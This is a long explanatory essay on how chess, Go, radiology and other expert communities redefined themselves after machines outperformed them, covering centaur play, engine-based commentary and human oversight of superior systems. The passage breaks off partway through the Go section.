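# How expert communities changed their view of themselves after machines surpassed them

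## What it means for a machine to surpass an expert community

An expert community is a group of people who share a difficult skill, train newcomers in it and judge one another's work. Examples include chess masters, professional players of the board game Go, radiologists (doctors who interpret medical scans), translators and research mathematicians. Since the late 1990s, computer programs have come to do some central task of each group about as well as its members, and far better in chess and Go. These communities still exist, and their members have argued about what the machines' results meant, changed how they train and what they admire in one another, and had to decide how far to trust a program that may be more accurate than they are. Their responses also matter for AI policy, because laws and companies rely on human experts to check AI systems, some of which outperform the experts checking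 them.

A machine surpasses an expert community when it does a defined task better than the best human experts. This definition doesn't cover whether the machine could do the rest of those experts' work, or whether anyone would want it to.

### The task, the job and the worker

Public discussion tends to merge three claims: that a machine is better at one measured task, such as finding a tumour in a set of test images; that it is better at every part of the job; and that employers will stop hiring people to do the job. Evidence about the first claim is usually the easiest to get, and commentators often cite it as if it settled the other two.

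In radiology, AI models beat humans on benchmarks (standardised tests), but hospitals still need radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) summarises Deena Mousa's explanation of why. The benchmark results have been hard to reproduce in hospitals, partly because most tools can diagnose only abnormalities that were common in their training data. Regulators and medical insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover systems that work without a doctor. Diagnosis also takes up only a minority of radiologists' time, and they spend some of the rest talking to patients and other clinicians.

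The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reads the same situation differently. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, but that AI was augmenting radiologists without automating their work. If he is right, AI's poor performance in hospitals cannot be the main reason radiologists keep their jobs. He suspects that labour economists leave something out when they treat a job as a bundle of tasks. He guesses that most people would deny that their own job splits into well-defined pieces that a machine could take over one by one, but find the idea plausible for jobs they understand less well.

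Some economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how much it costs to separate them. In the model of Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), a job is a weak bundle if a firm can cheaply give one task to the machine and leave the rest to a person. Less human labour is then needed unless customers buy much more of the service. In a strong bundle the tasks stay together, so AI improves the work and the person stays in the job. *The task is not the job* adds that organisations also allocate authority and settle conflicts, and that AI can help with this without replacing the people who do it. Even a detachable task does not automatically pass to AI. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) distinguishes between a firm adopting a technology, the firm assigning a particular task to an AI system, and a worker losing a job.

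The work left to people may become more or less valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to consider the client's aims and test a strategy.

Games fit this scheme badly. Nobody pays grandmasters, the holders of chess's highest title, to supply good moves, so a cheaper source of good moves does not by itself put them out of work. But a machine can replace them as the final authority on which move was best.

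### How a profession defines itself

The sociologist Andrew Abbott calls that kind of authority jurisdiction, meaning a profession's right to judge and perform a certain kind of work. *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (Abbott, 1998) plays down the licences, examinations and ethics codes usually taken for the marks of a profession, since none of them protects an occupation when new knowledge transforms its work or a rival takes part of it away. For instance, neither American lawyers nor accountants had a natural claim to advise clients about the financial side of the new income tax laws, and their fight over that right ended in a draw in the 1920s.

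Abbott observes that expertise can reside in people, in organisations and in things, such as a printed legal form or a calculating machine. In the 1990s he judged that expertise in things had not yet seriously threatened the professions, because it mostly affected their most routine work and because things cannot reproduce or change themselves. A chess engine, a program that plays the game and scores positions, doesn't fit that pattern, because it excels at what the best human players used to do best. Abbott also expected some human expertise to survive because only professionals can train new professionals, but a chess student can now learn a good deal from an engine. A review of his 1988 book, *The system of professions*, concludes that his theory can help predict where professions will fight over jurisdiction, but not who will win.

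Professions defend their jurisdiction partly by how they describe themselves. Thomas Gieryn, another sociologist, calls this boundary work, which means arguing over what counts as real expertise by crediting one's own side with qualities that a rival lacks. His *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) follows John Tyndall, who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall presented science as useful and empirical when the rival was the Church. But he presented it as theoretical, and valuable for its own sake like Homer's *Iliad*, when the rivals were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs, in the public's view, owed little to universities.

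Tyndall's two descriptions of science conflict, but Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith. Science is both practical and pure, and Tyndall emphasized the side that suited the occasion. The same caution applies when doctors or translators say that the most important part of their work is something a machine cannot do, because the claim may serve their interests and still be true.

Librarians went through a dispute of this kind when internet search engines appeared. Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin, two business professors, analysed 199 journal articles about the internet, written by and for American librarians over 22 years. The University of Oregon's *Researcher: Internet search engines prompted transformation for U.S. librarians* reports that librarians first dismissed search engines as a niche technology that would not spread. They then accepted that the engines could handle simple questions,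 but kept interpretation for themselves. Later they offered to collaborate with the search companies, which proceeded without them. Librarians finally worked on scholarly search tools and on search tied to library holdings. By then they saw themselves as interpreters who point readers to helpful material, and no longer as the person with the best answer.

Many of these librarians had been building their own searchable databases. According to the University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves*, Nelson and Irwin found it curious that people with such skills misread what internet search could become, and wrote of a "paradox of expertise". Journal articles record how members of a profession describe themselves, which can differ from what they do in their work. But because the articles are dated, readers can see how those descriptions change over time.

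### Four responses and the signs of each

The four responses that matter for the surpassed communities are denial, redefinition, teamwork and deference. Each needs a sign an outsider could observe, because otherwise almost any remark by an expert about a machine could be read as any of the four.

Denial is rejecting or explaining away evidence that the machine is better at the task. An expert in denial blames a defeat on tiredness, luck or unfair conditions, then finds a new excuse when the machine wins again under better conditions. The clearest sign of denial is that the expert demands stronger proof each time the machine meets the previous standard. Doubt alone is not denial, since early machines often were worse than their makers said. A sceptic who says in advance what result would convince them, and accepts it when it comes, is being reasonable.

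An expert community redefines its skill when it accepts the machine's result but changes what counts as the core of the skill to something humans still do better or are still wanted for. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, recently did this in a medical journal. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and answering for the outcome must stay with humans, however accurate AI becomes. No diagnostic test could refute that claim, because it is about responsibility. Showing that a whole profession has redefined itself requires comparing textbooks, examinations, prizes or journal articles from before and after the machine arrived, because a profession that always put accountability first has changed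 only its emphasis.

In teamwork, a person and a machine decide together, and the person is free to overrule the machine. Chess players call such a pair a centaur. The evidence of teamwork is that both contribute to the decisions, and that the person sometimes departs from the machine's suggestion and can explain why. A doctor who signs every machine reading unchanged for a year may not be contributing, but the record would look the same if the doctor had checked every reading and the machine had made no mistakes.

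Deference is accepting the machine's judgment without checking it independently. Examples include a commentator who drops an opinion as soon as the engine's score appears, with no new argument, and a professional who approves outputs faster than anyone could read them. Deference may be the best choice for someone who cannot beat the machine and has no time to investigate, but it becomes a problem when others believe that person has checked the machine's judgment.

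One person can show several of these responses in the same week, and their order can vary. The librarians began with dismissal and later went through redefinition, but they had no stage of deference.

### Words for judging the checkers

Oversight quality compares how often an overseer catches a machine's errors with how often the overseer overrules it when it is right. Both rates are necessary because a radiologist could catch every error by rejecting every machine reading, including the correct ones, or avoid overruling any correct reading by accepting them all, errors included.

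*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to work. In handover, a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately. An overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that without that power, oversight can create an illusion of human control and make people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

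That best case is called complementarity, which means that a human-machine team does better than either the human or the machine alone. Working as a team does not guarantee it. Complementarity is possible in principle because people and machines often make different kinds of mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out limits of the idea. A poor doctor and a poor program can achieve complementarity and still perform badly, because they only need to do better together than either does alone. Nor can anyone observe complementarity when a decision is being made, since measuring it requires the correct answers, and a person who had those would not need the machine.

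Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of this tendency and disregard or reverse the system's output. Awareness is a modest requirement because people who know about the bias can still show it.

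The opposite failing is underuse, which means giving a machine's advice less weight than its record deserves. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people work with automation, called the two failings misuse and disuse, and traced disuse largely to false alarms. Underuse differs from denial because it concerns conduct, so a doctor can praise a program in public and still underuse it by ignoring it on the ward.

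Skill loss is the decline of an ability that a person no longer practises because a machine does the work. It may take years to show, and perhaps shows only when the machine is absent. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a disagreement about how much it matters. Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which skills clinicians need to retain, and remarked that everybody is uncomfortable when the AI is not there. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, said he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but that fifteen or twenty years later they no longer need to. His example is reassuring where better technology removes the need for the old skill, but less so for an overseer, who may need that skill to notice the machine's mistakes.

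*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that developers build many AI systems to make decisions that are in some respect better than those of human experts. It is not obvious why the experts should then be able to correct the systems. They may be able to when checking an answer is easier than finding it, or when they have information about the case that the system lacks. How often either condition holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields.

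### Five communities, unequally surpassed

Chess, Go, radiology, translation and mathematics make a useful set because each has a recognisable central task and a body of people whose standing rests on it, while the stakes and the means of checking vary widely. A bad chess move costs a game and a missed tumour can cost a life. A computer can verify a suitably written proof step by step, but judging a translation takes a reader. The machines also arrived at different times:

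- 1997: Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals.
- 2016 onwards: radiologists faced a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machines would soon outdo them, and translators faced a new generation of systems built on such networks.
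- 2026: AI systems proved major open problems in mathematics.

The dates mark different kinds of events. Machines are indisputably better than people at chess and Go, and anyone can confirm this by playing against one. In radiology, the machine's advantage depends on the kind of scan and the abnormality, and in translation it depends on the languages and the type of text, so a sceptic in either field may be right about one task and wrong about another. The change in mathematics is so recent that the community's response has barely begun to settle.

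Radiology is especially likely to lead to overconfident lessons, because radiologists did not disappear as predicted and the story is easy to tell. *radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a forum post, argues against treating it as a telling case study because the profession has several attributes that other jobs may lack. The post does accept some lessons from the episode, including that offhand remarks by machine learning researchers are not reliable economic forecasts.

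## How chess players went from disputing the machine to accepting it as judge

Chess players have lived with stronger machines for longer than any other expert community, and their public argument over those machines began with an accusation of cheating. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) opens in 1985, when Garry Kasparov played thirty-two chess computers at the same time for more than five hours. In May 1997, as world champion, he lost a six-game match to IBM's Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½, and he did not believe that a computer alone had beaten him.

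### The charge that a human had helped

Kasparov's dispute with Deep Blue began in the second game, when he resigned on move 45 because he thought the computer had a clear path to victory. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, enthusiasts following the match online then found a move that would have forced a draw. During the match Kasparov hinted that a person had intervened, and he wanted an independent arbiter to look at the computer's log. The news agency Hina reported that at a press conference in Croatia in August, he called the match a scam and named four grandmasters who he said had interfered. He also pointed out that the machine had sometimes spent 13 minutes on a move when its programmed time was three. IBM denied the charge, and Kasparov never proved it.

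Human help between games was no secret, and the dispute was over whether anyone had helped Deep Blue during one. Joel Benjamin, one of the four accused grandmasters, had trained with Deep Blue's programmers, and The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* describes an idea they learned from him. Chess players like to open a file, a column of the board, by clearing it of pawns so that rooks and queens can attack along it. Benjamin showed the programmers that it can be stronger to put pieces on the file first and choose later when to open it. They added the idea to the code, and Deep Blue used it against Kasparov. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, still describes the contest as "machine and humans, versus a human", because IBM's team could alter the machine between games.

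The sociologist Fabian Anicker thinks the charge was plausible because of how engines then worked. No computer can calculate every line of a chess game to its end, he explains in *When machines take over* (2025), so an engine needs a way to score the positions where its calculation stops. In the 1990s, people wrote those scoring rules by hand. Chess masters explained what each piece was worth and which pawn structures were weak, and programmers turned the explanations into code. The engine added speed. A grandmaster may consider 100 positions before a move, while an engine may consider more than ten million.

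But masters know more than they can put into rules. Anicker quotes a commentator in 2024 who found certain weak squares ugly to look at but could not explain what was wrong with them. Engines without that kind of judgment excelled in chaotic positions, where precise calculation decides the game, but played poorly in quiet ones that called for a long-term plan. A grandmaster who supplied a few moves at the right moments would have made up for this weakness.

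Kasparov was explaining away a defeat, but he had some reason to doubt that the machine was stronger, since one match did not settle the question. In 2002 his successor as champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match with the engine Deep Fritz. Experts also did not yet treat an engine's score for a position as the truth. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the 1997 rematch, the commentators ran the engine Fritz during the games and compared its scores with their own views, and in the first game the two differed greatly.

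Kasparov eventually conceded that machines had surpassed humans at chess. In an interview with Holodny (2017), reported in *Artificial intelligence and the interplay between machine learning and humans*, he advised people to accept that machines reach decisions differently and to look at the result. Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* quotes Kasparov's book of the same year, which describes the contest in chess as "a few years of struggle for supremacy. Then, game over."

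### Playing as partners

By 1998 Kasparov had proposed an alternative to playing against computers. "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" he wrote. That June, in León, Spain, he played six games against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer, and the match ended 3–3. Kasparov named the format Advanced Chess. The player forms a plan, uses the engine to look for blunders and makes the final choice. He hoped that combining human strategy with machine calculation would produce the best chess ever played.

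The eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 were a better test of that hope. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team and with any computers, and some entrants let an engine play by itself. Many people expected the first event to be won by Hydra, a chess supercomputer whose backers in Abu Dhabi were also the sponsors. Two versions entered, one of them with no human involvement, and neither reached the quarter-finals, as ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reported. With four entrants left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess-playing entity in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

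Days later two amateurs won the tournament. Steven Cramton, a school sports coach, and Zackary Stephen, a database administrator, lived in New Hampshire and had ratings of 1685 and 1381, far below master level. They used three ordinary PCs. According to their own account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each man then analysed different lines, and when either found something strong, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, and they watched for the horizon effect, an engine's failure to account for moves just beyond the depth of its search.

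In the decisive game, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games against engines. At one point almost every engine preferred a quiet pawn move, but the two men played a queen move because it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen before he could advance his central pawns. They overruled their machines and could explain why, which is good evidence that they were contributing.

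Kasparov famously concluded from their victory that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. One tournament is limited evidence for such a general claim. The winners also knew more about chess than their ratings suggest, since Cramton had played for about nine years and both had prepared their openings thoroughly.

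Unaided machines soon did better. In June 2007 a 32-processor computer playing on its own finished first among 112 participants in the main stage of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It then came only sixth in the final, which the programmer Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master and an expert on one of the openings (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Much of the human contribution was preparation. Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, later observed that human-machine teams did best in events where everyone played everyone, and less well where players learned their next opponent at short notice.

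Nickel also directed a longer tournament in 2014, with 30 invited players. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of its 29 rounds. In 96 games against engines playing alone, centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53½ to 42½. That score overstates their advantage, because they had White, and so the first move, in 54 of the games. They won 20 of their 24 victories with White, and scored about 65 percent as White but less than 45 percent as Black. At those rates, an equal split of colours would have given them about 54 percent overall, a small edge that could be partly luck. One private engine, running on powerful hardware, had an even score against them.

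In explaining the results, Nickel describes how people both helped and hindered their teams. They could choose between moves that an engine rated equal, compare engines that disagreed and aim for positions the opposing engine handled badly. They also used time, made mistakes in operating the software and sometimes trusted it too much. In one game Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but several engines scored the resulting position as level or close to level, so he settled for an endgame that led to a draw. While Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move, his opponent noticed how strong the check was. In a later test, one leading engine needed 80 minutes to show even the first sign that the check might win.

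By 2017 an engine had won a major freestyle event outright, with the best centaur (a human playing with an engine's help) in third place. Kasparov said that year that he still expected a centaur with a suitable operator to outperform the best computers.

### When the human stopped adding anything

In 2017 DeepMind adapted its Go program to chess and removed the weakness the human partner had relied on. The new program, AlphaZero, had no handwritten rules for judging positions. It began with random moves, played an enormous number of games against itself and adjusted its evaluations based on who won. Leela Chess Zero, which used the same method, outperformed the best conventional engine in 2019 while calculating about a thousandth as many moves. Anicker compares its ability to pick out lines worth calculating to human intuition. It also played strategies that masters had not considered, such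 as squeezing opponents by pushing pawns along the edge of the board, which grandmasters quickly copied.

Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached. In April 2025, according to Anicker, the engine Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3642. Under the Elo system that chess uses, a player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. With a gap of 760 points, Carlsen at his best would be expected to score about one point in every eighty games against Stockfish. This is a rough guide, since engines earn their ratings against other engines and people against other people.

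A human partner can be much weaker than the machine and still be useful, because the partner only has to improve a few of its moves. Several top players nevertheless believe that humans can no longer do this. Anicker quotes a former challenger for the world title who said, while commentating in 2024, that ten years earlier an ordinary laptop and human knowledge would have been enough to face a supercomputer without fear. Now the player was not sure that working with a supercomputer would produce better results than leaving it to work alone. Vincent Keymer, one of the world's top twenty, said in 2023 that human players can no longer correct engines.

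In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, since nobody could enforce a ban. If people still added much to the engines' play, the better players should win games, but most games at the top end in draws. The International Correspondence Chess Federation ran one world cup final from August 2022 to June 2026 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position and so makes memorised openings useless. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that even there the organisers needed an extra tie-break to find a winner.

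Jon Edwards, a recent world champion of correspondence chess, still credits human planning. He has described a manoeuvre so long that the engine could not detect its purpose. By one count, though, his only two wins in the championship came when one opponent entered the wrong move and another withdrew. Draws are weak evidence that humans add nothing, since two teams that each gain a little from their human member will also draw. A real test would match an experienced correspondence player using an engine against the same engine alone, with days for each move. Engines still have blind spots, and people have collected unusual problems that defeat the best programs but that a human can solve by reasoning.

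David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein, two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used a simulation to ask why human help becomes harder to use. In *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) a program called Maia stands in for the person. It learned only from human games and plays like a strong amateur rated about 1900. Its partner is a version of Leela, which learned only from playing itself. When the two agree on a move, the team plays it, and when they disagree a "manager" chooses between their suggestions. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried three kinds of manager:

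- The expert is a strong engine that scores both suggested moves.
- The trained manager sees only the position, and learned from the results of earlier games which partner to trust in it.
- The oracle plays out both suggestions against an exact copy of the opponent and picks the one that turns out better.

Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish. In the first experiment they chose a weak version of Leela, roughly as strong as Maia. The scores below are points per game:

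| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with the expert, shallow search | 0.478 |
| Team with the expert, best result | 0.501 |
| Team with the trained manager | 0.544 |
| Team with the oracle | 0.799 |

All three managers achieved complementarity. Greater chess strength helped the expert surprisingly little. At its deepest setting it would have scored 0.942 playing for itself, yet its team barely reached half a point per game. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a very strong manager judges each move as if it were going to play the rest of the game, even though weaker players will have to follow the move up. The trained manager did better without seeing the suggested moves. It learned some chess even though nobody had given it the rules, since it attended more to pieces under attack. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that a manager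 needs some knowledge of the game, but need not know more than the players.

They then paired the same Maia with stronger and stronger partners. When the gap was smallest, teams run by the expert or the trained manager still played better than Leela alone. At the two larger gaps only the oracle's team did, but it played considerably better. The oracle seldom took Maia's advice, so Maia's useful contributions must have been few but important, and the other managers could not tell which they were. Centaurs may have declined for the same reason. People perhaps still had good ideas, but too rarely for anyone to know when to prefer them to the engine's.

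The oracle probably exaggerates what a real team could gain, since it knows how the opponent will reply. The simulation included no people, and its teams could only choose between two finished suggestions, whereas Cramton and Stephen questioned their engines and directed them towards particular lines. An earlier study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found no correspondence between players' results in ordinary tournaments and their results as centaurs, and concluded that centaurs need a different set of skills from chess knowledge.

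### The engine as judge

Anicker studied how chess commentators changed the way they talk about engines. He collected transcripts of about 271 hours of English-language commentary, some 2.2 million words, from events held between 2013 and 2024. These were five world championships and six Candidates tournaments, which decide who challenges the champion. For most events he chose four or five broadcasts at random. He searched the text for words such as "engine", "computer" and "human", looked at the grammar around them and then read the important passages closely. He also drew on several years of following chess forums, interviews and videos.

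At the 2013 world championship, the commentators worked without engines. "We are trying to give the human perspective", one of them told viewers. They feared that if they showed the best move, the broadcast would become only about whether the players found it. But anyone at home with an engine could see at once when the commentators were wrong, and distinguished masters sometimes puzzled over a position that half their audience understood.

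The 2014 championship introduced a compromise that became standard. An evaluation bar beside the board shows how strongly the engine favours White or Black, but its recommended moves stay hidden. When a player errs, the bar may swing sharply, and the commentators have to work out why. Anicker found that they usually start from the bar and quickly withdraw or soften an opinion when the bar moves against them. He argues that a hybrid of person and engine now does the commentary, with the person looking for an explanation of the verdict the engine provides. Go broadcasts later went through a similar change.

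The commentators defer to the engine's evaluation, but they still work out the reasons for it. Their deference does little harm here, because viewers can see the evaluation bar and nobody assumes the commentators have checked it independently.

The engine also became the standard for measuring human play. An accuracy score measures how closely a player's moves matched the engine's preferred moves, and a game in which neither side deviated from them would score 100 percent. Under some definitions, a "mistake" is a move that causes a small drop in the engine's evaluation, and a "blunder" causes a larger one. The standard shifts, because newer engines may evaluate the same position differently. Keymer considers the great games of the past too inaccurate to be of much use to players today.

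Commentators qualified their praise when the engine rated a move lower than they did. They called the move good "practically speaking", which Anicker counted 24 times, or "from a human point of view", which he counted five times. They also spoke as if engines had opinions, using "the engine says" or "the computer says" 158 times. These are small numbers in 2.2 million words. Talking about engines this way was also not new, since Anicker found it throughout the period. His case that authority moved to the machine therefore depends on his reading of particular passages and on the change in how broadcasters presented the games.

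Anicker distinguishes between weak and strong agency to describe the change. A weak agent is something that people treat as having plans and opinions, as they have long done with chess computers. A strong agent also has the authority to decide what counts as a good move and who counts as a good player. In art, critics, collectors and recognised artists hold this kind of authority. In chess, grandmasters used to hold it, then shared it with their engines, and in his view the engines alone now hold it. This authority is much like Abbott's jurisdiction, except that a tool has taken it over rather than a rival profession.

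From this history he derives four phases that a field may pass through:

1. The machine is too weak to be of much use.
2. People who use the machine do better than people who do not. Chess reached this phase, which he calls hybridization, in the 1980s and 1990s, when players began to analyse openings and chaotic positions with computers.
3. The machine is better overall, but people can still improve its results with knowledge it lacks. He calls this asymmetric complementarity and dates it in chess from 1997 to the arrival of engines that taught themselves.
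4. Human interference no longer improves the machine's results, and the machine alone judges what is correct.

The freestyle results broadly support the existence of the third phase but suggest that it faded gradually, since unaided machines were already winning stages of tournaments in 2007, ten years before AlphaZero. Players in the fourth phase still make their own decisions. They reject engine lines that don't suit their style or that no human could follow, but they don't claim that their choice is objectively better.

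### Why the game prospered

Chess lost its standing as the highest test of human intellect and became more popular. A classical game can last five to seven hours, and spectators spend much of that time watching two people think. The small public for serious chess used to study the games in magazines weeks later. Streaming brought in a far wider audience, and the evaluation bar let viewers who could not judge a position follow the drama. They could see a champion throw away a win before the champion noticed. According to Anicker, audiences value human players for their capacity to fight, suffer and make mistakes.

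Chess.com, now the leading online platform, built on this by promoting faster games, which have less dead time and produce more errors. Some events also added heart-rate monitors or a "confessional booth" where players talk to the audience mid-game. Even moderate players could make a living as commentators by telling stories with an engine's help. One elite player said at the 2024 Candidates tournament that he would not be playing if he could not make videos about his games afterwards.

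Carlsen said something similar in 2025. *Undefeated Keymer Wins Weissenhaus Knockout* reports that, after playing on in a game he could easily have drawn, he explained that "we are entertainers" and that chess is also supposed to be fun. This is a clear example of redefinition, because he now places the value of the work in the contest between people.

The format Carlsen was playing is partly a response to engines, because shuffled starting positions keep players from relying on openings that an engine prepared for them. Organisers now call this format "freestyle chess" and allow no computer help, so the term has nearly reversed its meaning since 2005. The international federation, FIDE, recognised world championships in the format in 2019 and 2022 under the name Fischer Random, and in February 2026 it recognised the first under the freestyle name. *FIDE Freestyle Chess World Championship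 2026 (Games and Results)* (Crowther, 2026) lists the time control as ten minutes per player plus five seconds a move. Carlsen won the title with the help of a game that would get a low accuracy score, since he had been completely lost in it (FIDE, 2026).

Traditional title matches are still held, and the players are getting younger. Gukesh Dommaraju became champion in 2024 at the age of 18. On 24 November 2026 he began a 14-game title defence in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov, a player of his own generation with strong recent results, according to ChessBase's *The young king faces his toughest challenge* (2026). Anicker thinks engines favour the young by giving everyone access to the best chess knowledge and making decades of experience less valuable.

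It is hard to say how much engines contributed to the chess boom, because they spread at the same time as streaming and online play, either of which might have enlarged the audience by itself. Engines at least did not spoil the game, because they found no forced win or draw that players could memorise, and people could still enjoy chess without being the best at it. Other fields may or may not share those advantages.

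### What players learned from machines

Chess computers were improving human play long before they could beat a champion. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, two business scholars, measured this in *Training with AI* by using the Cold War as a pair of natural experiments. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but the machines were practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka followed many thousands of players from 1970 to 2000 and found no systematic difference between the two groups before 1977. Western players then gained on Soviet players while only the West had the machines, and the groups converged afterwards, as expected if the machines helped.

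The average gain was about 11 Elo points, which made a player rated 2000 about three percent more likely to beat a previously equal opponent who had no access. This probably understates the benefit of using the computers, because the average includes everyone in a region where they were on sale, even people who never used one. The estimated improvement in move quality, measured by how far each move fell short of the best one available, was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

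Much besides chess computers changed for Soviet players around 1989, so the convergence might have had other causes, but further results make the computers a more likely explanation. Early models were better opponents as Black, so people usually trained against them as White, and Western players improved more as White. Only players weaker than the best computer then on sale saw these gains. Those with few chess events nearby gained most, which suggests that the computers were replacing scarce human partners.

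Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at exploiting a human opponent's blunder. Computers don't blunder from tiredness or distraction as people do, so players who trained with them had less practice at punishing such mistakes.

Today's professionals train with engines that are far too strong for them. They memorise long opening sequences from engine analysis, often without fully understanding them, and go wrong soon after an opponent leaves the sequence. A commentator at the 2024 world championship called this gap between a player's preparation and understanding "terrible". It gives opponents a reason to play a slightly inferior move early, so that the player has to think without memorised analysis sooner.

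According to Anicker, *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) found that elite players have tended to play less precisely in the past few years, but could not explain why. Anicker suggests that the players are deliberately leaving the lines that engines have explored, to confuse one another. He has not tested the idea, which would require separating deliberate second-best moves from ordinary errors. If he is right, a falling accuracy score is partly a sign of skill, because the players have learned that the move an engine ranks highest is not always the best one to play against a human.

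## Whether Go professionals improved by learning from the machine

Go players had far less time than chess players to get used to a stronger machine. Until October 2015 no program had beaten a professional without a handicap, and within three years anyone with a good graphics card could run a program stronger than any professional. Databases hold tens of thousands of professional games from before and after these programs appeared, so researchers can measure what players learned from them.

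In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives compensation points, called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. Play tends to start in the corners, where experts rely on joseki, established sequences of moves that leave both sides about equal. Later, fights in different parts of the board begin to affect one another. A professional game typically lasts a little over 200 moves.

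### Lee Sedol after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 in their March 2016 match in Seoul, but he lost 4–1. He had reasons to be confident. Go players had easily beaten promising programs before, and according to Go Magic, an online Go school, early AlphaGo followed established openings, played conservatively and sometimes missed opportunities. It had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, but Fan was far weaker than Lee. The program then improved greatly in the five months before it played Lee.

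Lee told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right, and that he had to study Go more. Unlike Kasparov, he did not suspect cheating. Some players still thought Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, had a chance against a newer version of AlphaGo in May 2017, but he lost all three games. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat.

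Since then he has talked more about what Go lost than about his own defeat. Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes him as saying that he learned Go as an art, but that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". A related complaint is that engines turned a lifelong inner search, like a monk's, into study at a computer. Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* disputes this.

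In July 2026 Lee spoke to business leaders on the Korean island of Jeju. *Lee Sedol Says AI Will Widen Social Gaps* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying that the AlphaGo of early 2017 had amazed him. He could not even be amazed by AlphaGo Zero, which appeared later that year and learned without human games, because he did not understand the intention behind its moves. He also said that only humans have conviction, philosophy and narrative. This is redefinition, though he applied it to people in general and not to Go skill.

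Professionals who kept competing learned from the engine, often without fully understanding it. One leading woman player told *MIT Technology Review* that she learns from it more by developing an intuition than by reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, said in the same article that top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind the engine's moves.

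### Better moves once engines became public

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, the engine Leela Zero chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either one:

gap = chance of winning after the engine's move − chance of winning after the human's move

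A gap of zero means the human's move was as good as the engine's. The average gap was 3.5 percentage points, and the median was 1.7.

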